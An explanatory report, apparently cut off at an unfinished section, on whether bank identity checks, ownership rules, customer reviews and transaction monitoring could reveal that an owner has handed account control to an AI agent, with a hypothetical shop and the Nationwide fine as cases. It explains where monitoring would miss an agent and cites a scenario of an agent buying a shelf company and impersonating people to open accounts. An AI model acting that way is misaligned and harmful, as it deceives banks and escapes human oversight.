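# Verifying human control of AI-operated firms and accounts

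## What it means to hand control of an account to an AI agent

When someone opens a bank account, the bank checks who that person is. For a company, it also checks who owns the company. The bank then monitors the account for activity that does not fit what it knows about the customer. These checks exist mainly to keep criminal money out of the financial system. They are based on the assumption that the person who passed the check, or another person acting for them, continues to make decisions about the account, which was a safe assumption for most of their history.

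AI agents weaken that assumption. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. With access to a business account, it can pay suppliers, issue refunds and buy advertising, and the owner can supervise it closely or not at all. A handover is the point at which an agent makes an account's decisions and the verified person no longer effectively supervises them. The United States has no separate regime for accounts that agents run. In *Your money, their agent*, the accounting firm KPMG advises companies to assume that the existing duties apply. Those duties determine what a bank looks at, and therefore what it could notice.

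### From opening the account to reporting suspicion

In a hypothetical example, one person owns and runs an online kitchenware shop. About 300 payments a month pass through its account, covering supplier invoices, postage, advertising, refunds and incoming card payments. The owner applies for a business account, and the bank begins its know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is.

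The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard for these checks. It adopted its current Recommendations in 2012 and last updated them in June 2026. *Recommendation 10*, as published by FATF's Caribbean sister body, CFATF, sets out four steps. The bank identifies the customer and verifies the identity from independent documents or data. It identifies the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company. It finds out what the account is for. Then, throughout the relationship, it checks that transactions fit what it knows about the customer.

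Countries write this standard into law differently. The US rule, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, requires a bank to obtain at least a customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth. The bank's procedures must let it form a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. The rule extends to people with authority or control over a company's account only where the bank cannot verify the company by ordinary means. It does not cover who will operate the account later. FATF's standard goes a little further by also requiring the bank to identify any person who claims to act for the customer and to confirm that person's authority. That duty would cover a bookkeeper with a separate login, but probably not software that works through the owner's login, because the software is not a person and does not present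 itself as acting for anybody.

The bank next builds a picture of normal activity. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, calls for a customer risk profile as a baseline for judging later transactions. (FFIEC is the joint council of US bank regulators; the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.) For a risky customer, the profile may include financial statements, expected transaction volumes and the names of major suppliers. For a low-risk one, the types of business and account may be enough. The kitchenware shop is among the lowest-risk business customers, so the bank's baseline for it may contain little detail.

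Ongoing due diligence is the duty to keep this information current and to check that activity fits it. AMLA (2026), the European Union's new anti-money-laundering authority, describes the aim as "a clear and current understanding" of the relationship. US banks have no blanket duty to update files at fixed intervals. They update when an event gives them reason to, such as a change of ownership, a change in the business, or a significant and unexplained change in account activity. The EU's 2024 regulation allows at most one year between updates for higher-risk customers and five years for all others (Springlex, 2024). US policy is moving towards fewer repeat questions. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a proposal of 17 November 2026 from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, to make permanent an exemption that spares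 banks from collecting owner information again each time a company opens another account.

Meanwhile, transaction monitoring automatically screens the payments for patterns that need human review. The FFIEC distinguishes systems that apply fixed rules from systems that adapt. A fixed rule might flag cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000, just below the level at which a bank must report cash to the government, or a series of $3,000 deposits totaling $30,000 within 15 days. An adaptive system compares an account's activity with its own past activity or with that of similar customers. When a payment or pattern meets the criteria, the system sends an alert for review.

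An investigator then studies the account history and customer file, looks for outside information and recommends what to do. Sanction Scanner's vendor guide, *AML Alert Investigation Workflow*, estimates that a senior analyst spends two to eight hours on an escalated case. A designated officer or a committee decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR, called a suspicious transaction report in some countries) with the authorities. The usual US test covers transactions of $5,000 or more where the bank has reason to suspect illegal activity or an attempt to evade the reporting rules. It also covers transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose or are out of character for the customer, if the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

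Harmless events can trigger an alert, and FFIEC gives a property sale, an inheritance and a gift as examples. The 30-day deadline for filing a report therefore starts only when a review has given the bank grounds to suspect something, not when the system raises the alert. US agencies confirmed in joint answers of October 2025, which the Federal Reserve published, that a bank need not review the customer again after filing.

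At every stage the bank is looking for a false identity or a crime, and there is neither when an honest owner hands a legitimate shop to an agent. The payments still have a lawful purpose, and the bank would normally accept "I use software for that" as a reasonable explanation for odd timing. A bank could follow all of these procedures correctly and never ask who makes the shop's decisions.

### Four degrees of delegation

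Owners can delegate a little or a lot. Four degrees cover most of the range:

1. The human acts with software help. The agent compares supplier prices or drafts an order, and the owner decides and pays.
2. The agent proposes and the human approves. The agent prepares the week's payments, and no money leaves the account until the owner agrees.
3. The agent acts and the human reviews. Payments go out at once; the owner reads through them afterwards and corrects the agent where necessary.
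4. The agent acts and nobody reviews.

The fourth degree is a handover. The first is not, and neither are the second and third if the owner's approval or review is effective. Whether it is effective depends on what the owner does, and no software setting can guarantee it.

Researchers have drawn up many such scales, though mostly for another purpose. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The scales are not fully consistent with one another. In the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026), for example, "consultant" refers to the AI in one scale and to the human user in another.

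*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers the most useful scale for handovers because it defines each level by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, which is the first degree above. With an approver, the agent handles routine matters alone and makes contact only when it is stuck or needs a signature for something consequential. An observer can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise steer the agent. An observer who reads the logs every morning is at the same level as one who never opens them, so the third and fourth degrees can share a level, although the distinction between them matters most here.

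The gap arises because Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's developers designed it to work without the user. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a similar scale, based on what the agent may do: only propose actions, act after human approval, act alone within limits, or also pass authority to other agents. Either scale can accurately describe an agent on the day it is installed, but a handover also depends on what the owner does in the months that follow.

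Approval is the clearest case where control on paper differs from control in practice. Three hundred payments a month is roughly 70 a week. If the shop's owner approves all 70 in one minute on Sunday evening, each payment gets less than a second of attention. The shop is then formally at the second degree but in practice close to the fourth. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems for agents that seek approval. They also point out that if a user can let an agent earn revenue with one simple approval, the agent carries a similar risk to one that needs no approval.

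A different problem with after-the-fact review is delay. An owner who checks payments each evening can catch a bad supplier after one order. If the owner waits until the end of the quarter, they can still learn what happened and change the agent's instructions, but the money has probably gone. It is hard to say how long the delay can be before review no longer counts as supervision.

An owner can also delegate only some decisions. The agent might handle postage and refunds alone while the owner approves every supplier invoice above $500. The agent would then control most payments by number, but the owner might still control most of the money. An owner's attention can also fade over months, so that control doesn't pass on any particular day. A two-week holiday with the agent in sole charge would meet the definition of a handover, which would end when the owner resumed control. Measuring how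 quickly a method detects handovers requires a starting date, which real cases may not have.

### Operation, identity and control

Operating an account means carrying out its actions. Controlling it means being able to understand, stop and redirect those actions, and using that ability. Banking rules also define "control" in a legal sense, based on ownership and senior positions. Under that definition, a shop's owner stays in control whatever an AI agent does with the account.

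Claims about detecting AI agents often treat three separate questions as one: whether software is operating the account, which software it is, and whether the human still controls the account.

Detecting that software operates an account does not show whether a person supervises it. For example, a firm with twelve employees might use a payroll program that calculates wages and tax on the 28th of each month and sends twelve payments within a few seconds. A detector that reports "software" is correct, and the bank may even recognise the product. Yet the owner may have set every salary, may check the total before each run, and may have stopped last month's run because somebody had left. In a second firm, the owner has not opened the program for two years and could not name the people it pays. The payments look the same to the bank in both cases. The second owner has stopped supervising the account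 but has not handed control to an AI agent, because a payroll program follows fixed instructions and makes no choices of its own.

The opposite error is also possible when an owner asks an agent what to pay, then types in each payment by hand without checking it. The bank would see a person at a familiar keyboard and might wrongly conclude that the person operating the account also makes the decisions.

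Some examples that commentators give of agents in banking are closer to payroll than to a handover of control. In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, Zor Gorelov of the advisory firm Klaros Group imagines a customer whose assistant checks her balance every day and moves anything above $2,000 into savings. The customer chose this rule, can state it in one sentence and can cancel it. Gorelov warns that such transfers can confuse systems that look for abnormal human behaviour, and they may. But if a bank flagged her account as no longer under human control, it would be mistaking an answer to the first question for an answer to the third.

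The industry is putting much of its effort into the second question, through "know your agent" schemes that let banks and merchants recognise particular agents. Gordon (2026), in *'Know your agent'*, reports how Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, described the task to a business forum that September: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" An owner who has stopped paying attention could answer all three questions truthfully, since the agent is a known product that belongs to the owner and the owner authorised it. But control has to continue after the owner authorises the agent, which may happen only once.

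### The shop in month seven

For six months, the kitchenware shop's owner makes every decision. In the seventh month, the owner gives an AI agent full operating authority and stops checking its work. The agent chooses what to reorder, sets prices, answers customers, pays suppliers and grants refunds. Developers have already let AI models run small shops as experiments. For simplicity, suppose the agent works in the browser on the owner's laptop and signs in with the owner's credentials.

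| What the bank can see | Months one to six | From month seven |
|---|---|---|
| Name and beneficial owner | The verified owner | The same |
| Device | The owner's laptop | The same |
| Login | The owner's credentials | The same |
| Products | Kitchenware | The same at first; the agent may add or drop lines |
| Suppliers | A settled group | The same at first; the agent may switch |
| Number of payments | About 300 a month | About 300, unless the agent changes the business |
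| Hours of activity | Mostly evenings and weekends | Possibly any hour |
| Typing and mouse movement, if the bank records them | The owner's | The software's, or none |

The biggest change, in who decides, has no row, because the bank never held a record of it.

The handover doesn't make anything in the customer file untrue. Under FATF's standard, a bank may rely on its earlier checks unless it comes to doubt them. CFATF lists one ground for doubt as a material change in how the account operates that does not fit the customer's business profile. The shop's operation has changed about as much as it could, but its payments still fit the profile of a small kitchenware shop, so the bank has no occasion to ask. In the EU, draft guidelines would make behavioural or transactional anomalies a trigger for review, according to the law firm CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring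 under Article 26(5) AMLR*, but this would help only if the agent behaved anomalously.

An account's activity might show a bank that an agent is operating it. KPMG lists round-the-clock activity and bursts of very small payments among its warning signs. But an owner can tell an agent to work only in the evenings, and ordinary scheduling software can send payments at four in the morning while the owner keeps full control. Other signs are just as ambiguous. If the agent ran on a rented server instead of the owner's laptop, the bank would see an unfamiliar device, as it would if the owner had bought a new computer. A change of supplier may be the agent's choice, or the old supplier may have raised its prices.

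An account that someone opened under a false identity is a different problem, because the person named in the bank's records never had control to hand over.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

Since every visible sign of a handover has an innocent explanation, any detection method will flag some owners who are still in charge. Two different figures describe how often this happens, and banks and researchers often use the same name for both.

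Suppose a bank has 10,000 business accounts, and humans have handed control of 100 of them to AI agents. The base rate, the share of all accounts with a handover, is 1%. A detection method flags 80 of those 100 accounts, so its sensitivity, the share of handovers it flags, is 80%. It also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 accounts that humans still control, so its false positive rate, the share of human-controlled accounts it flags, is 5%.

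The staff who review the alerts receive 575 cases, 495 of which are wrong. The false alarm share, the share of all alerts that prove wrong, is therefore 86%. Banks often call this second figure their "false positive rate" for a practical reason. Investigators record an outcome when they close each alert, and one of the standard outcomes in Sanction Scanner's guide is "close as a false positive", so a bank can easily calculate those closures as a share of all alerts. To work out the other figure, the bank would have to know which of its unflagged accounts humans still control.

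A vendor that advertises a 5% false positive rate and a bank that complains that 86% of flags are false alarms may therefore be talking about the same system. The false alarm share also depends on what fraction of accounts have been handed over. If 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts had been handed over, the same method would correctly flag 800 of them and wrongly flag 450 others. The false alarm share would drop to 36%, while the false positive rate would still be 5%.

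Whether an alert counts as wrong also depends on what the reviewer was looking for. Suppose monitoring flags the kitchenware shop in month eight because it paid several suppliers at three in the morning. The investigator finds familiar suppliers, ordinary amounts and an owner with a clean record, and closes the case as a false positive. The bank's records now list the alert as a mistake, although it was a false positive only for money laundering and correctly indicated the handover to an AI agent.

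## Ownership records and repeat customer checks

In month eight, the kitchenware shop's customer file would correctly list the owner as beneficial owner, because the owner still holds every share. Ownership records could reveal a handover only if the rules defined "control" so that the owner no longer had it, and repeat customer checks could do so only if they came soon enough and included the right question.

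### How the rules define control

Under FATF's standard, a bank looks for a company's beneficial owner in up to three steps. It starts with ownership and looks for any natural person whose stake is large enough to control the company. Countries choose the threshold, often 25%. The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 uses that figure: according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), the Act covers anyone who owns or controls at least 25% of a company or exercises "substantial control" over it. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress.)

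If nobody has such a stake, or if the bank doubts that the large shareholders are in charge, the bank looks for a person who controls the company "by other means". A major lender or a relative of the director may be able to dictate the company's decisions. MemberCheck's *Preventing misuse of legal persons*, a compliance vendor's summary of FATF's guidance, also mentions debt that the holder can convert into voting shares, which can give influence over the company to someone who doesn't yet own any shares.

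If that search fails too, the bank identifies the senior managing official instead, such as the chief executive. NameScan's *What is a Beneficial Owner?*, another vendor guide, describes recording this official as the beneficial owner. The official may own no part of the firm and may take orders from somebody the bank has not found.

These steps always end by naming a human. Open Ownership, which helps governments build ownership registers, notes in *Predictions and facts* that a beneficial owner must by definition be a natural person, so most national laws rule out a computer program. The same piece acknowledges that AI may hold effective control in legitimate companies. The steps don't cover that case, so a bank that followed them would pass over the agent and record the nearest person.

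The rules also treat control as a power, whether or not anyone uses it. Under FATF's 2014 guidance, a person can count as controlling a company without ever exercising that control, for example by enjoying the use of its assets. This helps banks catch criminals who hide behind nominees, people who lend their names to a company, but it doesn't help with a handover, where the owner still has the power and has stopped using it.

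### The shop's file after the handover

The kitchenware shop's owner holds 100% of the shares, so the bank's search ends at the first step. The file is formally correct, but the bank never checks for control by other means.

Suppose instead that five friends own the shop equally. None of them reaches the 25% ownership threshold, so the bank looks for someone who controls the shop by other means. The agent sets the prices and chooses and pays the suppliers, but it is not a natural person, so the bank records the managing director, one of the five friends. This file is also formally correct, even though the director last logged in three months ago.

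The record would probably be wrong if the owner's nephew had installed the agent and were the only person who could change its instructions. The nephew could then fairly be said to control the firm by means other than ownership, and the bank ought to know about him. Open Ownership says more generally that wider use of AI in business decisions may change which people a company has to report. Ownership rules can therefore cover a handover in which a second human directs the agent, but someone would have to tell the bank about the nephew, because the shareholding alone would give it no reason to look for him.

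### Who owns a company that AI runs?

In May 2025 Andres Knobel, a researcher at the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, described four ways in which AI might take part in setting up and controlling companies. In the first, a person uses AI to invent a false identity and registers a company under it. In the second, a person uses AI to register companies automatically. Humans stay in control in both cases, which Knobel treats as new versions of old problems, namely nominees and the ready-made "shelf" companies that agents create for sale. In the third, a person sets up a company and allows only AI to control it. In the fourth, AI both sets up and controls the company.

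The kitchenware shop fits the third scenario. Knobel distinguishes this scenario from automation that follows fixed instructions, such as a program that buys gold below one price and sells it above another. In that case, the human who gave the instructions still controls the company. Knobel argues that when AI decides with "substantial autonomy", a founder who has no technical background and simply pays for the service could not reasonably count as a beneficial owner based on control. The founder might still legally count as one because of their shares.

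That argument may be too strong in the shop's case. An owner who doesn't know how the agent picks suppliers can still cancel the subscription, change the bank password or close the business. But the owner has lost the habit of intervening, and perhaps the knowledge needed to tell when to intervene.

Knobel proposes adding benefit to the definition of a beneficial owner, so that a human who profits from an AI-controlled company would count as one. Colombia already takes account of benefits such as the right to dividends. The idea is most useful in the fourth scenario, where a person tells an AI system to make money and the system creates a company in which that person holds no shares. Tracing the profits may then be the only way to identify a human. In the shop's case, the profits go to the owner, whom the bank already has on file. The proposal is very broad, since it covers anyone who benefits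 "in some way", including lenders, landlords and employees. A workable rule would need a threshold, and a company that kept its profits might have no obvious beneficiary for years.

Knobel takes the fourth scenario further in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025), an article he calls exploratory. In his example, an agent told to design the most appealing shoe might decide to test its appeal by selling shoes, then buy a shelf company and open bank accounts by impersonating people. Knobel suggests that such "humanless companies" may already exist without anybody checking. Open Ownership says in its undated piece that it knows of no case in which AI has owned and controlled a company without human involvement.

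Knobel proposes that every company have at least one liable human. Countries could require that person to live in the country and prove their identity in person, for instance at a police station or a bank. The check would apply when a company is formed and whenever its ownership changes, because an AI agent could otherwise buy an existing company. Knobel would suspend all remote company formation until there is a reliable way to verify video.

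That would be a heavy burden on ordinary founders, who in Estonia can set up a company online in under two hours. An agent could also hire a nominee to appear in person, as Knobel acknowledges, though that would leave somebody to hold liable. The shop would pass easily because a human founded it and its ownership did not change in month seven.

### Companies owned by humans and run by AIs

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal form for companies run openly by AIs. An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, but the law would require identifiable humans to own it. The owners would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and only acts carrying that certificate would bind the A-corp. The manager could give other AIs narrower permissions, such as permission to pay invoices but not to borrow.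 Existing company law does not allow for this. Delaware, for example, requires a company's directors to be natural persons.

The proposal addresses two identification problems. The first, "thin" identity, is tying each AI action to a responsible human, which Arbel and colleagues compare to a bank's know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Each A-corp has a unique certificate, so anyone could trace a certified action to the A-corp's owners. The owners could then be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

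The second problem, "thick" identity, is to tell AI agents apart so that the law can penalise the right one. This is difficult because an AI system can copy itself, split up or disappear. The argument that A-corps would solve this problem is based on economic incentives. AIs need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and an A-corp would hold both. A manager that gave broad permissions to an AI with different goals would risk losing those resources, so it would have a reason to choose carefully. A-corps with careless managers would eventually run out of money, and the survivors would each pursue a consistent set of goals and take care to avoid fines.

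The A-corp legal form would show a bank that AIs run the company, which today's files leave out. But the bank still would not know how closely the owner watches the company, since an owner who reads every contract would hold the same kind of certificate as one who has not looked since the first day.

Arbel and colleagues consider the objections that the proposal treats AIs too much like people, that an AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop doing so, and that AI-run companies could gradually take power away from humans. The economic argument also has a weakness, since a badly run A-corp can do a lot of damage before it goes bankrupt, and a fine does not deter a company with nothing left to lose.

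The practical difficulty in using A-corp registration to detect handovers is adoption. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to be insufficient and discuss legal mandates. An owner who lets an agent use their own login has no obvious reason to register an A-corp, and the authorities could enforce a mandate against that owner only after finding out that an agent was running the shop.

### What ownership registers can add

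A bank could in principle compare its own file with an official register of owners. In March 2022, FATF agreed tougher standards that require countries to ensure the authorities can get adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on who really owns companies. Its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) helps countries apply those standards.

The United States, by contrast, has narrowed its ownership reporting requirements. FinCEN opened a national ownership database in January 2024, and in March 2025 it exempted all US companies and US persons from reporting. GAO found that the exemption cut the number of covered entities by about 99%, from about 32.5 million to about 124,000. Six federal law enforcement agencies had access to the database under a pilot programme. Their searches fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low until March 2026, and three of the six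 left the pilot. FinCEN attributed the decline to lawsuits, changes to the programme and the exemption.

In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete what US persons had already reported. The rule took effect on 14 August, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and only about their non-US owners. In March the database held about 16.4 million reports, roughly 15,000 of them from foreign companies. Banks still have a separate duty to identify the owners of their business customers. Only a few of the more than 140 jurisdictions in the 2025 Financial Secrecy Index offer a public ownership register, according to ACAMS Today.

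The loss makes little difference for a handover like the shop's, because a complete register would have listed the same owner before and after month seven. It matters more in the nephew's case, because the Act's "substantial control" test might have required the company to report him, and the bank could then have noticed that the two records differed.

Ownership records also depend on someone having checked identities. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman ran a field experiment to test whether agents who form companies for clients do this. Their team posed as customers, some ordinary and some with clear signs of corruption or links to terrorism, and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 agents in 182 countries. In 48% of replies, agents did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. Agents in tax havens followed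 the rules more often than agents in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding agents of the rules did not improve compliance, and offering to pay extra to avoid them made it worse.

Those figures are more than a decade old, and they measure how often formation agents asked for identification in their first reply to a new customer's enquiry. Asking for identification is much easier than noticing, years later, that the customer no longer runs the company.

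### A repeat check, step by step

Firms repeat customer checks either on a schedule or in response to an event. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, explains both in its *Final Notice* (2025) penalising Nationwide Building Society. In a periodic review, the firm re-examines a customer relationship at an interval that depends on the customer's risk rating. An event-driven review happens outside that schedule, when something occurs that affects the risk. UK firms decide which events count and, as under FATF's standard, may rely on an earlier identity check unless they come to doubt it.

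The UK rules, like the US ones, set no standard number of years between customer reviews. From October 2018, Nationwide's policy was to review high-risk customers every two years, standard-risk every three and low-risk every five. The EU's one-year and five-year limits apply from July 2027.

These intervals are long compared with the time a handover takes. The agent takes control of the kitchenware shop six months after the account opens. If the bank reviews the shop at the EU's five-year limit, the review comes four and a half years after the handover. If handovers happen at random points in the review cycle, the average wait for a review would be two and a half years with a five-year interval and six months with a one-year interval.

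An event could bring the review forward. The table lists some common triggers and whether the shop's handover would set them off.

| Event | Would the handover set it off? |
|---|---|
| Ownership or directors change | No |
| The customer applies for another account or product | Only if the agent applies for one |
| Payments are unusually large, complex or hard to explain | Only if the agent changes the business |
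| The bank comes to doubt its earlier information | Probably not, because the information is still accurate |
| A member of staff reports something odd | Only if somebody deals with the shop and notices |

A FinCEN order of 13 February 2026 weakened the link between new accounts and ownership checks in the US by exempting businesses from repeat checks when they open further accounts. *FinCEN Order Amends Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), from the credit union regulator NCUA, explains that credit unions may limit the check to particular circumstances, including when a customer opens a first account. Another, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, is knowledge of facts that "reasonably call into question the reliability" of earlier information.

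If the shop's agent opened a savings account in month nine, the bank would therefore not have to check the owner again. The check required under the old rule would have produced the same name, so the bank loses little except a reason to make contact. WilmerHale, which welcomes the change, sees little value in collecting the same information repeatedly. The proposal to make this relief permanent is open for comment until 19 January 2027. It would also confirm that banks may ask about owners' immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it. Its main changes do not address who runs the business from day to day.

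Once a review begins, the bank may ask the customer to confirm or update the details it has on file, such as the address, the owners, the type of business and the expected turnover. The shop's owner could answer truthfully in five minutes, and so could the agent if it reads the owner's email and has the company's documents.

A bank could add a direct question, such as whether software makes payments that nobody approves in advance. Many honest owners would probably say yes, so this is the easiest improvement available. But the answer would depend on how well owners judge their own supervision. An owner who approves 70 payments in a minute every Sunday might sincerely reply that a human approves everything. A sincere but mistaken owner would find it harder to pass a live check of what they can still do.

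The reviewer then confirms or changes the customer's risk rating. A higher rating means closer monitoring and an earlier next review. Banks base these ratings on factors such as the customer's country, line of business and any criminal record, none of which change in a handover. The shop therefore stays low-risk, and its next review may again be five years away. A low rating also tends to persist, because the bank rarely checks the customer and so has little chance to learn anything that would raise it.

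### Nationwide and the customers it knew about

Nationwide's case involves a different change, from personal to business use of an account, but it is unusually well documented. In December 2025 the FCA fined the building society £44,078,500 for weaknesses in its controls between October 2016 and July 2021. Nationwide had about 18 million customers in that period. It offered no business current accounts, and its terms prohibited customers from using personal ones for business.

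Some customers used personal accounts for business anyway. In October 2016, Nationwide's internal auditors told it that about 2,700 accounts were clearly handling business transactions. Each had received between 40 and 2,700 payments in a month, while the average personal customer received four. The auditors warned that Nationwide knew nothing about the businesses.

A project team began planning how to investigate and close such accounts. In September 2017 it recommended tolerating the risk for the time being, because Nationwide intended to launch a business account and could move these customers into it. Managers agreed, at first for three months. A risk assessment in February 2018 found that customers with business activity accounted for 10% of all internal suspicion reports and monitoring alerts, but Nationwide kept tolerating the risk until it dropped the planned product in about April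 2020. It approved its first agreed definition of business use in May 2021, four years and seven months after the audit.

Nationwide's customer files were too poor to be useful. It automatically rated customers as standard risk unless they fell into a few narrow categories, such as having been charged with or convicted of financial crime. In 2020 it rated just over 2,000 of its 18 million customers as high-risk, which its consultants called "exceptionally low". An improved assessment later identified more than 18,000 others as potentially high-risk. Nationwide began to collect fuller information in 2019, but only from new customers and existing ones who wanted another product, about 5% of the total in the first year. Its policy required periodic reviews, but it did not carry them out for customers outside the high-risk group. It had also postponed its project for event-driven reviews and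 had not finished it by July 2021.

Nationwide made little use of the information it did have when monitoring transactions. Apart from some rules for high-risk customers, it applied the same rules to every personal account, and staff looked at a customer's circumstances only after an alert. One customer with a declared income of £37,500 received two payments of £40,000 and one of £50,000 without triggering an alert. Nationwide considered lowering its thresholds after that case but decided against it, partly because false positives would have increased significantly.

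The most serious failure involved a person the FCA calls Customer A, who had opened a first account in 2014 with an address that contained the word "office". The account at issue showed very little activity before March 2020, when the government began paying employers to keep their staff during the pandemic. These furlough payments were for employers with a UK payroll, so their arrival in a personal account strongly suggested business use. Customer A had received about £100,000 of them by July 2020. That month, Nationwide's systems linked the customer to a suspected fraud network and a member of staff filed an internal report, but the reviewer decided the activity was not suspicious.

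In December 2020, Nationwide's internal auditors picked out the same account because it had received more furlough money than any other. Nationwide alerted the authorities in January 2021, but it neither restricted nor closed the account, and the FCA found no evidence that it asked the customer for more information. When call-centre staff raised fresh suspicions in March, another team took no action because an internal rule treated a second report within three months as unnecessary. The FCA pointed out that the law has no such exception. Stephenson Harwood's *Nationwide’s AML fine* notes that official guidance now tells firms to file a new report when new information adds to their suspicion.

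Customer A then received £26.01m in eight days. Nationwide had a rule for payments above £1m, but it did not cover Bacs, the UK payment system that carried the furlough money. The ordinary rules ran once a month on the previous month's activity, and staff had up to 20 working days to investigate an alert. By the time the alerts appeared, the tax authority had already found the fraud and was having the accounts frozen. In total Customer A had fraudulently obtained about £27.3m, of which roughly £800,000 was never recovered.

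The fine would have been almost £63m without a 30% discount for settling. The law firm Linklaters reports that the FCA rated the seriousness of the breach at level four out of five.

Nationwide is a single firm with unusually weak controls, so its record is a poor guide to how often banks in general miss a change of use. In 2019, its consultants rated the maturity of its transaction monitoring at stage two of five and that of its peers at stage four. Other banks have had failings too. The FCA counts 13 fines since 2021, totalling about £301m, for weak controls against money laundering.

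The signs of business use were nevertheless much clearer than those of a handover are likely to be. A trader's personal account may show ten times the usual number of incoming payments, or a type of payment meant only for employers, while the kitchenware shop might show no change in month seven. Even so, Nationwide struggled to count the accounts, mainly because most of the customers mixed personal and business payments. Its estimate rose from about 2,700 accounts in 2016 to 17,000 customers in late 2019. In July 2021 a statistical model produced a list of 133,200 customers who might need a review, and Nationwide eventually decided to close about 16,000 accounts. That is roughly one account for every eight customers on the list, although some of those customers may have had a little business activity that Nationwide chose to accept.

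The FCA also noted that because Nationwide had never asked these customers about their businesses, it could not tell what normal activity would look like, and business use might "become normalised". An agent's activity after a handover could become normalised in the same way at a bank that compares each account with its own recent past. If the kitchenware shop's bank first calculated a baseline at the end of month twelve, using the account's latest six months, every payment in that baseline would be the agent's.

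## Transaction monitoring and how well it works

Years can pass between customer reviews, but transaction monitoring covers every payment. For the kitchenware shop, it is the only routine check that would continue after month seven, and an alert could reach an analyst within weeks of the handover. Whether the system raises an alert depends on what it compares the payments with.

### From payment to alert

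*The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) describes a process that most banks share. Matthew Redhead, a researcher at the security think tank RUSI who used to work on financial crime at HSBC, wrote the paper for the Swift Institute, the research body of the payments network Swift. He conducted 63 interviews with bankers, regulators, police and technology specialists between March and August 2020, so the paper records how banks worked at that time.

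The monitoring system receives payment records from the bank's other systems, usually in daily, weekly or monthly batches after the money has moved. In 2020 a small but growing number of financial technology firms checked payments in real time and could hold them while somebody investigated. The monitoring system also uses the customer's profile. The shop's profile would contain a low risk rating and assign it to a group of similar customers, such as small online retailers.

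Most systems rely mainly on fixed rules. The rules cover heavy or unusual use of the bank's services, odd patterns of deposits and withdrawals (especially in cash), transfers that are unusually large, fast or circular, and payments that involve high-risk people or places. Banks often set a minimum amount for each rule and vary it between groups of customers. They base the rules partly on their own risk assessments and partly on what Redhead calls "industry lore". One specialist told Redhead that setting up a system can feel like "a shot in the dark".

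Monitoring can instead compare the shop with similar businesses. If small online retailers typically refund 5% of their sales and the shop's agent refunds 15% to keep customers happy, the shop stands out. But if agents also ran most of the other shops in the group, 15% might be normal.

A system can also compare an account with its own past. Suppose the bank raises an alert when a month's payments exceed the average of the previous six months by 50%. If the agent doubled the shop's payments from 300 to 600 in one month, it would trigger an alert. If it raised them by 5% a month, they would double in a little over a year, but no month would be more than about 18% above the average.

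Finally, a machine-learning model can combine many measures of an account into one score, and the bank reviews the accounts with the highest scores. Engineers train a supervised model on past cases labelled as criminal or legitimate. An unsupervised model uses no labels and picks out accounts that differ from the rest.

### The shop before and after month seven

The table shows how typical versions of these tests apply to the shop when an agent runs the business as the owner did and when an agent changes the business.

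| Test | Owner decides | Agent carries on as before | Agent changes the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposits just under $10,000 | No alert; the shop takes no cash | No alert | No alert |
| Payments to a high-risk country | No alert | No alert | Alert if it finds a cheaper supplier there |
| Money leaves soon after it arrives | No alert | No alert | Possible alert if it pays suppliers as soon as card takings arrive |
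| Turnover far above the customer profile | Possible alert in the Christmas rush | Possible alert in the Christmas rush | Alert if sales grow well beyond the profile |
| Comparison with similar shops | No alert | No alert | Alert if refunds, for example, become unusually high |
| Comparison with the shop's own past | Possible alert in the Christmas rush | Possible alert in the Christmas rush | Alert if the change is sudden |
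| Supervised score | Low | Low | Higher only if the pattern resembles past crime cases |

The first two columns of results are the same, so monitoring would not show the bank that an agent had taken over if the agent copied the owner. An agent that changed the business could set off several alerts, but an owner who made the same decisions would set off the same ones.

Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, told a conference panel in 2026 that he had recently built working agents in about ten minutes, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. He doubted that Truist's systems would distinguish the agents' activity from his own. Like the shop's agent, such software can use the customer's own device and login.

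Ward is well placed to judge, but his testimony described no test in which agents made a known number of payments and the bank counted how many it flagged. His doubt was also about whether the bank would notice software at work, not whether it would notice a handover.

### What analysts do with an alert

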